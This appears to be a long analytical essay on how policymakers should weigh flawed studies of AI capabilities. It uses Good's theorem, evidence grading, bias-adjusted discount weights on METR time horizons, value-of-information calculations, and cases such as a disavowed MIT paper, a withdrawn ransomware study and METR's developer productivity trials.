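In 1967, the mathematician I. J. Good published a general argument for using all the evidence. Good was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a gambler should prefer a probability based on many facts about a horse to one based on a single fact, if both are correct given the facts they use. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) identifies earlier versions of Good's answer in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

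Good compares two people who face the same choice. One acts at once and must pick the option that does best on average over everything a study might have found. The other sees the study first and can pick the best option for the actual result. The second person could always pick the first person's option, whatever the result, so seeing the study cannot lower the expected payoff. In symbols:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k)

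Here f(j,k) is the expected payoff of option j if the study gives result k, multiplied by the probability of that result. The left side is the value of seeing the result before choosing an option, and the right side is the value of choosing without seeing it. The two are equal if the same option is best for every result.

Suppose a safeguard brings a net benefit of 10 if progress is fast and a net loss of 12 if it is slow. At even odds it loses 1 on average, so an official with no study doesn't adopt it and gets 0. With the flawed study from the example, the official adopts the safeguard only after a report of fast progress, and gains 0.43 on average. A study known to be sound would be worth 3.3, so the flawed study is worth about an eighth as much.

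If the loss is 20 instead of 12, the official should adopt the safeguard only when at least 67% confident that progress is fast. An official who allows for the study's flaws will be at most 57% confident after reading it, so the study won't change the decision or do any harm. But an official who believes the study completely will be 82% confident, adopt the safeguard and lose about 2 on average. Good's theorem doesn't apply to this official, because it assumes people draw the right conclusion from the evidence.

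### Why governments are not ideal reasoners

The theorem also assumes that using evidence takes almost no money or effort and that looking at it does not change the situation. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" when stated without its presuppositions. Several of these presuppositions do not hold in government.

Officials have limited attention, and finding out how much a study's flaws matter can take far longer than reading it. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's human times appeared 20 months after the original graph. Few ministries can do this kind of analysis for every benchmark, and examining a poor study leaves less time for good ones.

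Advocates also choose which studies officials see. Suppose ten research groups each run a sound study, and a lobbyist passes on one that reports fast progress. If progress is slow, each study has a 20% chance of wrongly reporting fast progress, so the lobbyist has an 89% chance of finding at least one that does. If progress is fast, the lobbyist is practically certain to find one. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.12, lower than the 1.34 for a single, probably broken study that nobody picked. Officials should ask how a study reached them, as well as how good it is.

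A number can influence people even when they know it is meaningless. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The number on the wheel had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it was no evidence about the answer, but the median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

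This problem makes Witkin's third premise a reasonable argument for keeping some studies out of a debate. In the worked example, a reader who ignores a study reporting fast progress stays at 50%, about seven points too low, while one who takes it at face value ends up 25 points too high. If more than about three in ten readers would take the study at face value, and all the others would discount it perfectly, the average error is smaller when nobody sees it. A careful analyst should still give the study some weight in private, but might be right to leave it out of a minister's speech.

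### Exclusion rules and grading

Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case any more or less probable, which amounts to a likelihood ratio other than 1. But judges may exclude relevant evidence if the danger that jurors will overrate it or otherwise be misled substantially outweighs its value.

Scientific testimony must pass a further test. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to check an expert's methods before the jury hears the results. It suggested asking whether the theory can be tested and has been peer reviewed, how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether other scientists accept it.

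A fixed rule of this kind saves time, and it limits favouritism if officials adopt it before they know what the studies found. Someone free to weigh each study separately can always find a reason to trust the convenient ones. Institutions also sometimes exclude relevant information for reasons other than accuracy. Schurz's *The requirement of total evidence* discusses the conflict between using all the evidence and following anti-discrimination rules, which can require people to disregard an applicant's sex.

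But exclusion rules discard weak studies that would be persuasive together. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld a judge who had examined the studies behind a cancer claim one at a time and found each insufficient. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that scientists can legitimately reach a conclusion from the combined weight of all the studies. In the example of the three independent studies, a judge who threw out each one because it was probably broken would stay at 50% instead of reaching 71%.

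Strict rules would also discard most of the evidence on AI, including much of the current evidence. If officials ignored every benchmark without error estimates or statistical tests, they would exclude 84% of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed. Accepting only randomised trials would often leave them reading about old models, as readers of medical trials of AI already are.

Medicine mostly grades its evidence instead. Panels that write treatment guidelines often use a system called GRADE, which rates the combined evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low in certainty. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Panels lower the rating for five kinds of problem:

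- bias in how researchers ran the studies
- results that disagree with each other
- patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those the panel cares about
- too few data
- signs that researchers left unfavourable results unpublished

They can raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance when the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

The biology trial by Hong and colleagues would start with a high rating because it was randomised. A panel would probably lower that rating for the very wide confidence interval, and again because students in a well-equipped laboratory are poor stand-ins for people trying to build a weapon in secret. The final rating would be low or very low, but the panel would still report the result and the reasons for doubting it.

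GRADE also separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation, so a panel can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if, for example, patients would otherwise die. Once a judge excludes testimony, the court can't rely on it in reaching a verdict, whatever the stakes.

Even in medicine, reviewers sometimes give a study no weight. Under ROBINS-I, a tool they use alongside GRADE to assess studies without randomisation, they are supposed to leave out any study at "critical" risk of bias. Grading most studies and excluding the worst seems the best model for capability studies too. Officials have less need than jurors to exclude evidence, because they usually have expert staff to grade it, but they still need to exclude studies whose results have no connection with the truth.

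### A study with data nobody can trust

The paper on AI and scientific discovery that MIT disavowed in May 2025 belongs in that category. In it, a doctoral student described an AI tool that suggested new materials to more than a thousand scientists at an American company. Those who had the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, with the best scientists gaining the most. If nobody can say where the data came from, we have no reason to think a useless tool would have led to different results.

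The paper was widely covered before MIT's announcement. Futurism's *More than just embarrassing* lists the Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic among the outlets that covered it, and Stanford's page on the case adds The Economist.

The paper also reached the US Congress, as one of three case studies in the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025), a briefing for members and their staff. The other two studies, on programmers and customer service agents, found that AI helped less experienced workers most. The briefing attributed the difference between these findings and those of the materials paper to the tools, and did not mention that no journal had published the materials paper.

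Five days later Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, cited it in a speech. Lagarde (2025), in *The transformative power of AI*, said that early evidence suggested AI helps weaker workers most, but that the best performers gain most in "newer studies" of complex work. She concluded that AI would probably increase inequality in the labour market.

MIT's review was still confidential, so neither institution could have learned of the problem from MIT, and a rule against using disavowed papers would not have helped either of them. A rule against unpublished papers whose data outsiders cannot inspect would have worked, but it would also have excluded much of the best current research on AI.

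The Congressional Research Service then responded as officials should to a badly flawed study. It removed the paper, told readers why, and changed its conclusion. The revised briefing describes only studies in which less experienced workers gained most. The European Central Bank's online copy of Lagarde's speech still cited the paper in July 2026, with no correction. Lagarde's claim has some support without the paper, because the speech cites two other studies, on running a business and on investing. But both date from 2023, the same year as the "early" study she contrasts them with, so her claim that newer research points the other way is much weaker.

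MIT's statement includes a warning from the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the student had thanked in a footnote. They said they went public because the paper was influencing "discussions and projections about the effects of AI on science". Anyone who used the paper's figures in a forecast has to redo it, because deleting the citation would leave those figures in the forecast.

### A study that could hardly have found anything else

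The second case involved real data but a method that could not answer the question. In April 2025, two researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two employees of Safe Security, a cybersecurity company, published a working paper called *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that in 2023 and 2024 AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

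Siegel and colleagues had records of 2,811 attacks and linked 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" criminals. The attacks listed for the eight gangs in the paper's table also add up to 2,272. They thus labelled whole gangs as users of AI and counted every attack by those gangs, whether or not AI had played any part in it. The largest gang, LockBit, accounts for 815 of the attacks. The evidence for the labels was also thin. For Akira, which accounts for 314 attacks, the table cites a web page whose title describes the gang as "poised" to use AI in 2025, after the period the paper covers.

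The 80% figure therefore measures how much of the ransomware business eight large gangs controlled. It would have been the same whether AI had played a part in all of their attacks or almost none. Its likelihood ratio as evidence about how many attacks AI drives is about 1, and a larger sample of attacks would not have changed that.

The figure spread through the technology press. TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* repeated it as a finding. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) assured readers in September that it rested on "comprehensive, real-world data". Such articles all go back to the same table, so they don't independently confirm the figure, though they may appear to.

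TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who tracks many of the gangs, called the paper "almost complete nonsense", and that MIT Sloan took it down. Siegel promised a revised version and said the main points were that criminals were using AI more, that someone should find a way to measure this, and that companies could prepare. These points may well be true, but the 80% figure did not support them.

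Giving a study no weight means judging its claim by the other evidence. The claim could still be true. In October 2026 CBS News ran the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, an even higher figure than the withdrawn paper's 80%. The withdrawn paper is no reason to believe or reject the new number. An official should find out what counted as "linked" in the new report. If the 84% is based on labelling gangs, as the 80% was, it is just as uninformative. If it is based on traces of AI tools found in the individual attacks, it deserves some weight.

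## How much should a flawed study be discounted?

One way to decide how much weight a flawed study deserves is to narrow its claim to what the researchers tested, and then calculate how much the result should change an earlier estimate.

### Narrowing the claim

The same study can be good evidence for a narrow claim and nearly worthless for a broad one. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, suggests asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

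Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. Some developers cite high scores on it as proof of graduate-level scientific reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues find that the benchmark mostly supports a much narrower claim, that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A developer would need more evidence to claim the same for specialised sciences in general, because GPQA has no open-ended questions and leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering. GPQA scores give little support to claims about general reasoning. To support those, a developer would have to show, for instance, that models with high GPQA scores also do well on logical puzzles and real graduate exams.

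One way to judge whether a test matches a claim is to check the test's construct and external validity, whether it covers all the relevant cases, whether it agrees with an established measure, and what happens when people act on the score.

METR's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 also supports only a narrow claim, that the model succeeds about half the time on self-contained, clearly specified software tasks that take a skilled newcomer that long. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR advises readers to think of the human times as those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. The result therefore doesn't show that the model can do half a day of a programmer's usual work.

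GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks of that length, but its success rate varied widely between tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded at every attempt on about a third of the tasks, failed at every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks were which could rely on it completely for some of them.

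Narrowing the claim also removes some of the bias. METR's hired engineers were slow, which seriously distorts a claim about experienced staff but does not distort a claim about newcomers. If the official's decision depends on experienced staff, though, the claim about newcomers is the wrong one to use, and the analyst has to correct for the difference between the two groups.

### The discount weight

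Salaudeen and colleagues grade claims by judgement, which can warn an official about a study but cannot turn its result into a revised estimate. A standard formula from statistics can. The discount weight, w, is the share of the distance from the prior estimate to the study's result that the analyst should move:

w = τ² / (τ² + σ² + β²)

Here τ is the spread of the prior estimate, meaning roughly how far off the analyst expects it to be. The spread of the study's noise is σ, and the spread of its possible bias is β. Each spread is a standard deviation, so the analyst should think it about twice as likely that an error is smaller than the spread as that it is larger. The squares of the spreads are variances. The adjusted estimate is then:

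adjusted estimate = prior estimate + w × (study's result − prior estimate)

A precise, unbiased study gets a weight close to 1 if the analyst knew little beforehand. A large σ or a large β pushes the weight towards 0. The formula assumes that the errors are roughly bell-shaped and unrelated to each other, and that the bias is as likely to raise the result as to lower it.

Errors in time horizons are better expressed as ratios than as minutes, so the calculation measures them in doublings, on a logarithmic scale. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which is 3.49 doublings. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation (σ) is 0.89 doublings.

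ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.20 doublings. The analyst can use this shift for β.

The prior is the analyst's own. Suppose it is one hour with a spread of two doublings, so the analyst would bet two to one that the true horizon lies between 15 minutes and four hours. These numbers are only for illustration. They give:

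w = 2² / (2² + 0.89² + 1.20²) = 4 / 6.24 = 0.64

METR's result is 2.27 doublings above one hour. Moving 64% of that distance raises the estimate by 1.45 doublings, to about 2 hours 45 minutes. If the analyst ignored the possible bias, the weight would be 0.83 and the estimate about 3 hours 40 minutes.

The answer depends heavily on the prior and on how broad the claim is:

| Prior estimate and its spread | Bias ignored | Bias spread of a factor of 2.3 | Bias spread of a factor of 10 |
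|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes, two doublings | 2 h 55 min | 1 h 40 min | 30 min |
| 1 hour, one doubling | 2 h 25 min | 1 h 40 min | 1 h 10 min |
| 1 hour, two doublings | 3 h 40 min | 2 h 45 min | 1 h 30 min |
| 8 hours, two doublings | 5 h 15 min | 5 h 45 min | 7 h |

The last column is for readers who want to apply METR's number to office work in general. A factor of 10 may be too small, since METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve reading a computer screen.

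Discounting a study pulls the estimate towards the analyst's prior, which can put it above or below the study's figure. An analyst who expected eight hours, for example, ends up above METR's figure. The study also reduces disagreement between analysts. The estimates in the first and last rows differ by a factor of 32 before the study and, with a bias spread of 2.3, by a factor of about 3.5 after it.

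A larger discount can also make an extreme result more likely. In the main example, allowing for bias lowers the best estimate but widens the 95% range to between about half an hour and 14 hours. It also raises the chance that the true horizon exceeds 16 hours from about 0.5% to 1.7%. An official who worries mainly about unexpectedly capable models should therefore be more concerned after learning that the study may be biased.

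With this prior, the weight falls below 5% only if β exceeds a factor of about 400, so the formula gives little support to Witkin's advice to ignore the graph when judging models on tasks like METR's.

### Biases with a known direction

If an analyst knows the direction of a study's bias, the first step is to adjust the result to correct for it, and the second is to weight the adjusted result. Widening the error bars alone would leave the estimate centered on the wrong value.

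For example, leaving out failed human attempts biases METR's task lengths downwards, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also notes. A correction of 37%, near the middle of ErnestScribbler's range, raises the result for Claude Opus 4.5 to 6 hours 36 minutes. With the same prior and weight, the adjusted estimate rises from 2 hours 45 minutes to about 3 hours 20 minutes.

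If the decision concerns experienced staff, the analyst also has to correct for newcomers being slower. The smallest gap METR observed between its recruits and the maintainers was a factor of five. Dividing by five lowers the corrected result to 79 minutes and the adjusted estimate to about 1 hour 10 minutes. The two answers differ by a factor of almost three, although they use the same data and prior.

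Experts sometimes disagree about the direction of a study's error. METR (2026) suggested that noise in the task lengths makes its 80% horizons too short, perhaps by about 20%. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are too long by roughly a factor of ten. An analyst who can't tell which is right should leave the estimate unchanged and use a larger β.

### Studies that share a bias

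Averaging several studies reduces noise, but it does nothing about an error they all share. If n studies have the same bias, the variance of their average is

β² + σ²/n

In the worked example, a single study has an error variance of 2.24, about two thirds of which comes from bias. Four such studies would reduce the variance to 1.64, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to 1.44. With more studies, the weight would rise from 0.64 to at most 0.73.

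Two studies with unrelated biases deserve more weight than two that share a bias. If each has the same noise and the same spread of bias as METR's study, their average has a variance of 1.12 and gets a weight of 0.78. A government that can pay for one more study should therefore choose one that uses a different method rather than repeat the old one.

A shared bias can also enter through the prior. An analyst might use METR's earlier estimate for GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes, as the prior for Claude Opus 4.5. But METR used the same human times for both models. If those times are too long, the prior and the new result are both too high, and combining them as if they were independent makes the answer look more certain than it is.

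A shared bias does much less harm to comparisons between models than to estimates of a single model's horizon. In METR's figures, Claude Opus 4.5 has 2.1 times the horizon of GPT-5, and that ratio would not change if every human completion time were double its true value. METR accordingly describes the error bars on comparisons as a bit smaller than those on single horizons. An official who only needs to know whether a new model is much better than the last one can use a smaller β than someone who needs the horizon itself.

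### How estimates age

METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 describes one model, and it will be as good a description in five years as it is now. But officials usually want to know what the best available AI can do, and for that purpose the figure goes out of date quickly. To bring it up to date, an analyst multiplies it by

2^(age of the estimate / doubling time)

With the doubling time of 3.6 months that accompanied METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, a year contains 3.3 doublings, so a year-old horizon is too low by a factor of about 10. The adjusted estimate of 2 hours 45 minutes would become about 28 hours. (The prior ages as well, since the analyst's guess of one hour was also about the models of a year ago.)

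*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update, calculates that the factor would be only 3.3 at the older pace of one doubling every seven months. An analyst who isn't sure which pace applies faces a threefold range in the correction and should add this uncertainty to β. The faster pace fits better here, because by November 2026 the leading models had reached about a working week on METR's new tasks, roughly eight times the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 a year before.

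A study's age soon matters more than most of the flaws critics argue about. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a published horizon falls behind the best models by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months. Even an excellent six-month review of whether METR timed its engineers correctly may give officials an answer about models that are no longer the best.

### How medical researchers put numbers on bias

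β is the weakest point of the calculation, because someone has to choose it. Medical statisticians have developed a procedure for choosing it. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) tried the procedure on eight studies of an injection for pregnant women.

If a woman with Rhesus negative blood carries a Rhesus positive baby, her body may produce antibodies that harm a later child. An injection of anti-D immunoglobulin can prevent this. In 2002, Britain's National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE) recommended offering it routinely during pregnancy, although most of the evidence was poor. Only one of the eight studies was a randomised trial, and several compared treated women with women from earlier years. NICE relied mainly on the two studies it considered most relevant.

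Turner and colleagues kept all eight studies. They first wrote down the exact question that the decision depended on. Then, for each study, they described an ideal version that had the same aims but was carried out without mistakes. Differences between the real study and the ideal one are internal biases, such as more women dropping out of one group than the other. Differences between the ideal study and the target question are external biases, such as a different population. This second comparison is much like Stanford's question about whether the test matches the claim.

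Four assessors then independently estimated the size of each bias. For an internal bias, they asked what effect the flaw might have produced if the injection did nothing. They marked a range they thought twice as likely to contain the answer as to miss it, because people judge such ranges better than ranges meant to be almost certain. The centre of the range gave the shift, and half its width gave the spread, on a logarithmic scale. Biases that grow with the true effect, such as those from a different dose, needed a separate calculation. Turner and colleagues added up the biases for each study and pooled the four assessors' answers.

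In one Swedish study, two of 529 treated women developed antibodies, compared with ten of 645 untreated women. The odds ratio was 0.24 (95% interval 0.05 to 1.10), so treatment appeared to cut the odds by about three quarters. After adjustment the ratio was 0.37 (0.03 to 4.68), so the study alone could hardly rule anything out.

Together, the eight studies held up much better. Their combined odds ratio was 0.28 (interval 0.17 to 0.46) before adjustment and 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56) after. The adjustment almost tripled the variance, equivalent to reducing the number of cases from 90 to about 35, but the injection still clearly worked. NICE's two studies had given 0.37 (0.21 to 0.65). That interval is narrower than the adjusted one partly because it wasn't adjusted for bias.

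The largest study was discounted the most, and adjusting for the biases that do not depend on the size of the effect nearly doubled its standard error. This is because adding β² makes the biggest difference when σ² is small. The same applies to AI benchmarks with thousands of questions, whose tiny error bars can make them look very reliable. Almost all of the discount for such a benchmark has to come from β.

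Turner and colleagues advise against scoring each study for quality and weighting it by that score. Many of the faults that lower a score may have nothing to do with bias, and a score cannot show whether a bias makes the result too high or too low.

An analyst could ask nearly the same question about METR's study. If the model's true horizon were one hour, what horizon might METR have reported just because its engineers worked slowly? Several people should answer separately, preferably before they see the result. The formula assumes that the bias estimate does not depend on the result, and an analyst who already knows the result can easily find a large bias if the result is unwelcome.

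### Are the bias terms just guesses?

One objection is that all this makes guesswork look scientific. The four assessors in the anti-D example were the paper's own authors, and they set their ranges by judgement. Nobody has measured the true β for METR's graph either. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 shows what would happen if METR's timings were off by the typical difference between two people, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

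Leaving β out amounts to setting it to zero, which is also a guess, and a much worse one, since METR acknowledges that its human times have systematic errors. A rough guess is often enough. In the worked example, cutting the bias spread from a factor of 2.3 to 1.5 raises the estimate from 2 hours 45 minutes to about 3 hours 25 minutes, while increasing it to a factor of four lowers the estimate to about two hours. Changing the prior can shift the estimate more than that.

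Evidence can also improve guesses about the size of a bias. In *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis*, Rhodes, Turner and colleagues describe a method that estimates biases from a large collection of past medical studies. They set out to combine these estimates with the judgement of experts who have examined each trial.

AI research has no comparable collection, but we can compare results for the same model on different benchmarks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates time horizons on a separate set of machine-learning tasks and gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 37.7 hours, about three times METR's 12. It gives GPT-5 14.5 hours, more than six times METR's estimate. If both benchmarks are equally prone to error and their errors are unrelated, the typical gap between them should be √2 times the error of either one, measured in doublings. Gaps of three to six times then suggest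 a spread of roughly 2.3 to 3.7. This is a crude estimate from two models, and part of each gap is noise or a real difference between the kinds of task. Still, it suggests that 2.3 is not exaggerated, and may be too low for a claim that goes beyond METR's own tasks.

The objection still has some force when the analyst has a stake in the answer, because if they can choose β freely, they can put the adjusted estimate almost anywhere between the prior and the study's result. Fixing β in advance and reporting the estimate for several values of β makes this harder.

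### Reporting bounds

The economist Charles Manski would object to the single number at the end. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), he uses "incredible certitude" to mean exact predictions and estimates that rest on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. An estimate of 2 hours 45 minutes based on an invented prior would be an example if an analyst gave it to a minister without explanation.

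Manski wants researchers to start with assumptions weak enough for almost everyone to accept, and to report the range of answers these allow. They can then add stronger assumptions one at a time and show how much each one narrows the range. Readers who reject an assumption can use the range reported before it was added.

For Claude Opus 4.5, an analyst might assume that METR's interval captures the noise and that bias shifts the horizon by at most a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizon then lies between 47 minutes and 47 hours. This range is wide, even though it rests on a stronger assumption about bias than the worked example, which leaves about a one-in-three chance of a larger bias. If METR's human times are not too short, the upper bound falls to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR thinks its times are probably too long, but an analyst who gives weight to the failed human attempts might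 not accept this step. The analyst needs the prior to reach 2 hours 45 minutes.

Ranges are unpopular with the people who have to use them. When Manski presented early work on bounds in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman replied, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." The US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed laws will cost, still gives single figures. In March 2017 it predicted that a Republican health bill would reduce federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It said the estimate was uncertain but gave no range. Manski proposes that the office publish a low and a high figure for each bill, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles of the possible outcomes, and keep a central estimate if Congress must have one.

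Manski finds little evidence for one defence of single numbers, that the public generally cannot cope with uncertainty. He accepts that single numbers make decisions easier, which is another defence, but points out that the decisions may be worse if the number is wrong.

Whether a range is precise enough depends on the decision. Suppose an official wants to require a safeguard for models with a horizon above 30 minutes. The range from 47 minutes to 47 hours is entirely above that threshold, so the official can act without choosing a prior or settling the argument about METR's engineers. If the threshold is eight hours, the range extends to both sides of it. In the worked example, the chance that the model is over eight hours is about 10%, but that figure depends on a prior the official may have no reason to share.

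## When is it better to wait for a better study?

If the evidence leaves a decision open, an official can wait for a better study. By Good's theorem, free evidence never makes the expected outcome worse for someone who interprets it correctly. But a better study takes months, and the harm it concerns may happen in the meantime. Whether to wait depends on how much the study is likely to improve the decision and how much harm the delay allows.

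### What a study is worth

The value of information is how much better an official can expect a decision to turn out if they see a study first. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new AI model has a dangerous capability. If it does, it will cause $100 million in harm unless someone adds a safeguard, which costs $20 million and prevents all of the harm.

Acting now leads to a certain loss of 20, while doing nothing leads to an average loss of 30, so an official who has to choose without a study should act.

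With perfect information, the official would know whether the capability is real, and would pay 20 in 30% of cases and nothing in the rest, or 6 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth 20 − 6 = 14, and no study of this question can be worth more.

Real studies make mistakes. Take one that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the capability is real. There is a 38% chance that it reports danger (24% correctly and 14% as a false alarm). The official should then be 63% confident that the danger is real, and add the safeguard. There is a 62% chance that it reports no danger, including a 6% chance that it misses a real one. After such a report, the probability of danger is 9.7%, and the expected harm of about 10 is less than the cost of the safeguard, so the official should do without it. The average cost is:

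0.38 × 20 + 0.06 × 100 = 13.6

The study is worth 20 − 13.6 = 6.4, less than half the value of perfect information.

### What the wait costs

The figure of 6.4 applies only if the result arrives at once. If the official leaves the model unguarded until the study ends, some of the harm may occur before then. The expected harm is 30, so a quick calculation suggests that waiting is better only if less than 6.4/30, or about 21%, of that harm would occur during the wait.

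That limit is right if the whole 100 is still to come when the study ends, so that any harm during the wait is extra. If 100 is the total, including harm during the wait, the quick calculation counts some harm twice. When the study misses a real danger, the calculation adds the full 100, even though it has already counted the part that happened during the wait. Without the double counting, the expected loss from waiting is 13.6 + 24f, where f is the share of the harm that falls during the wait. This is below 20 as long as f is less than about 27%.

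More accurate studies justify longer waits:

| How often the study is right | Value if the result arrives at once | Largest share of a fixed total harm that can fall during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | None |
| 70% | 2.6 | 12% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 27% |
| 90% | 10.2 | 38% |
| 100% | 14 | 47% |

If the harm is spread evenly over three years, the official can wait a little under ten months for the 80% study. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues took almost eight months from first session to publication, which is just within that limit. For the official to wait for a two-year trial, the harm would have to be spread over at least seven and a half years.

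The official can wait longer when harm grows over time. If annual harm doubles every year, only a seventh of a three-year total falls in the first year, so the official could wait a full year for the 80% study. The official has less time to wait when harm comes early, for instance because criminals exploit a new model before its targets have improved their defences.

### Studies that cannot change the decision

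More research is worth nothing to an official who would do the same thing whatever it found. In the example, the safeguard is worth using whenever the probability of danger is above 20%. A study that is right only 60% of the time can lower that probability from 30% to 22%, so the safeguard would still be worth using. An official who used the safeguard only if the study found danger would lose 21.2 on average, more than by using the safeguard without the study.

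Whether a study is worth waiting for depends as much on the official's starting belief as on the study's quality. A result from the 80% study multiplies or divides the odds of danger by four. Someone who starts above 50% will still be above the 20% threshold after a reassuring result, and someone who starts below about 6% will still be under it after an alarming one, so neither has any reason to wait.

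Research is also less useful when the safeguard costs less. If the safeguard cost 5 instead of 20, it would be worth adding whenever the probability of danger was above 5%. Even a reassuring result from the 80% study would leave that probability at 9.7%, so the official should add the safeguard without waiting.

Officials can check for this problem before they commission a study by writing down what they would do after each possible result. If they would do the same thing in every case, the study cannot help with that decision, though it may help with others.

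### Results that are out of date on arrival

A study can also lose its value because the models change while it is under way. Suppose the 80% study reports no danger, but newer models have come out since it began. If there is more than about an 11% chance that they have a dangerous capability the old model lacked, the total probability of danger is back above 20%. The official should then add the safeguard after all, so waiting has achieved nothing.

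Alarming results stay valid longer than reassuring ones, because a newer model can usually do what an older one could. That doesn't help here, since the official would add the safeguard even without a study, and only a reassuring result could change the decision.

If the safeguard cost 40, the official would do nothing at first, because the expected harm is only 30. An alarming result would change that decision, which makes the 80% study worth 8.8, and the warning would probably still apply to later models. A slow study is therefore riskier for an official inclined to act and waiting for reassurance than for one inclined to do nothing and looking for a warning.

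### METR's trial of developer productivity

METR's first trial with software developers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, shows how quickly such a result can become outdated. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each submitted a list of real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, which took about two hours on average. METR then randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers defined the tasks before learning which ones allowed AI, they could not make AI look productive by splitting one job into several.

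The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They typically recorded their screens. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

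METR examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI and so used it where it didn't help. They already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. With AI they spent less of their time writing code and more of it writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them.

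The paper warned that the result might not hold for smaller or less familiar projects and that rapid progress could soon produce a speedup even in the same setting. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) called it "a snapshot of early-2025 AI capabilities".

### How people used the result

The trial was published on 10 July 2025. Newman (2025) wrote that day in *Not So Fast* that AI coding tools "can actually reduce productivity", and Reuters, Fortune and TechCrunch soon covered the trial. In *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, Marcus contrasted the trial with untrustworthy anecdotes from people who work at AI companies. This was a fair use of the trial, because its participants had misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

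The Atlantic's *Just How Bad Would an AI Bubble Be?* (2025) went much further in September. It opened with the trial and argued that the promise of productivity gains, which seemed "very far from materializing", was propping up the entire US economy. By then METR had started its second trial, using newer tools.

A study of 16 people working on projects they knew unusually well could not support a claim that broad even when the study was new. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, estimates what repeated trials might find if their results varied as much as those of trials in medicine and economics. Even without further progress in AI, the estimates range from tasks taking 55% less time with AI to taking 193% more. The reanalysis puts the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%.

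At least one senior official relied on older evidence instead. In February 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, spoke of growing evidence that AI assistants make workers faster and more accurate. His speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026), cited two papers on programmers from 2023 and 2024 but not METR's trial, which was seven months old and had found the opposite.

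### The update of February 2026

A week after Barr's speech, METR published the results of its second trial in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). The trial had data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, the estimate was now an 18% speedup, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, it was a 4% speedup, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

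METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it called its biased data "only very weak evidence" for how much AI's effect on their speed had changed.

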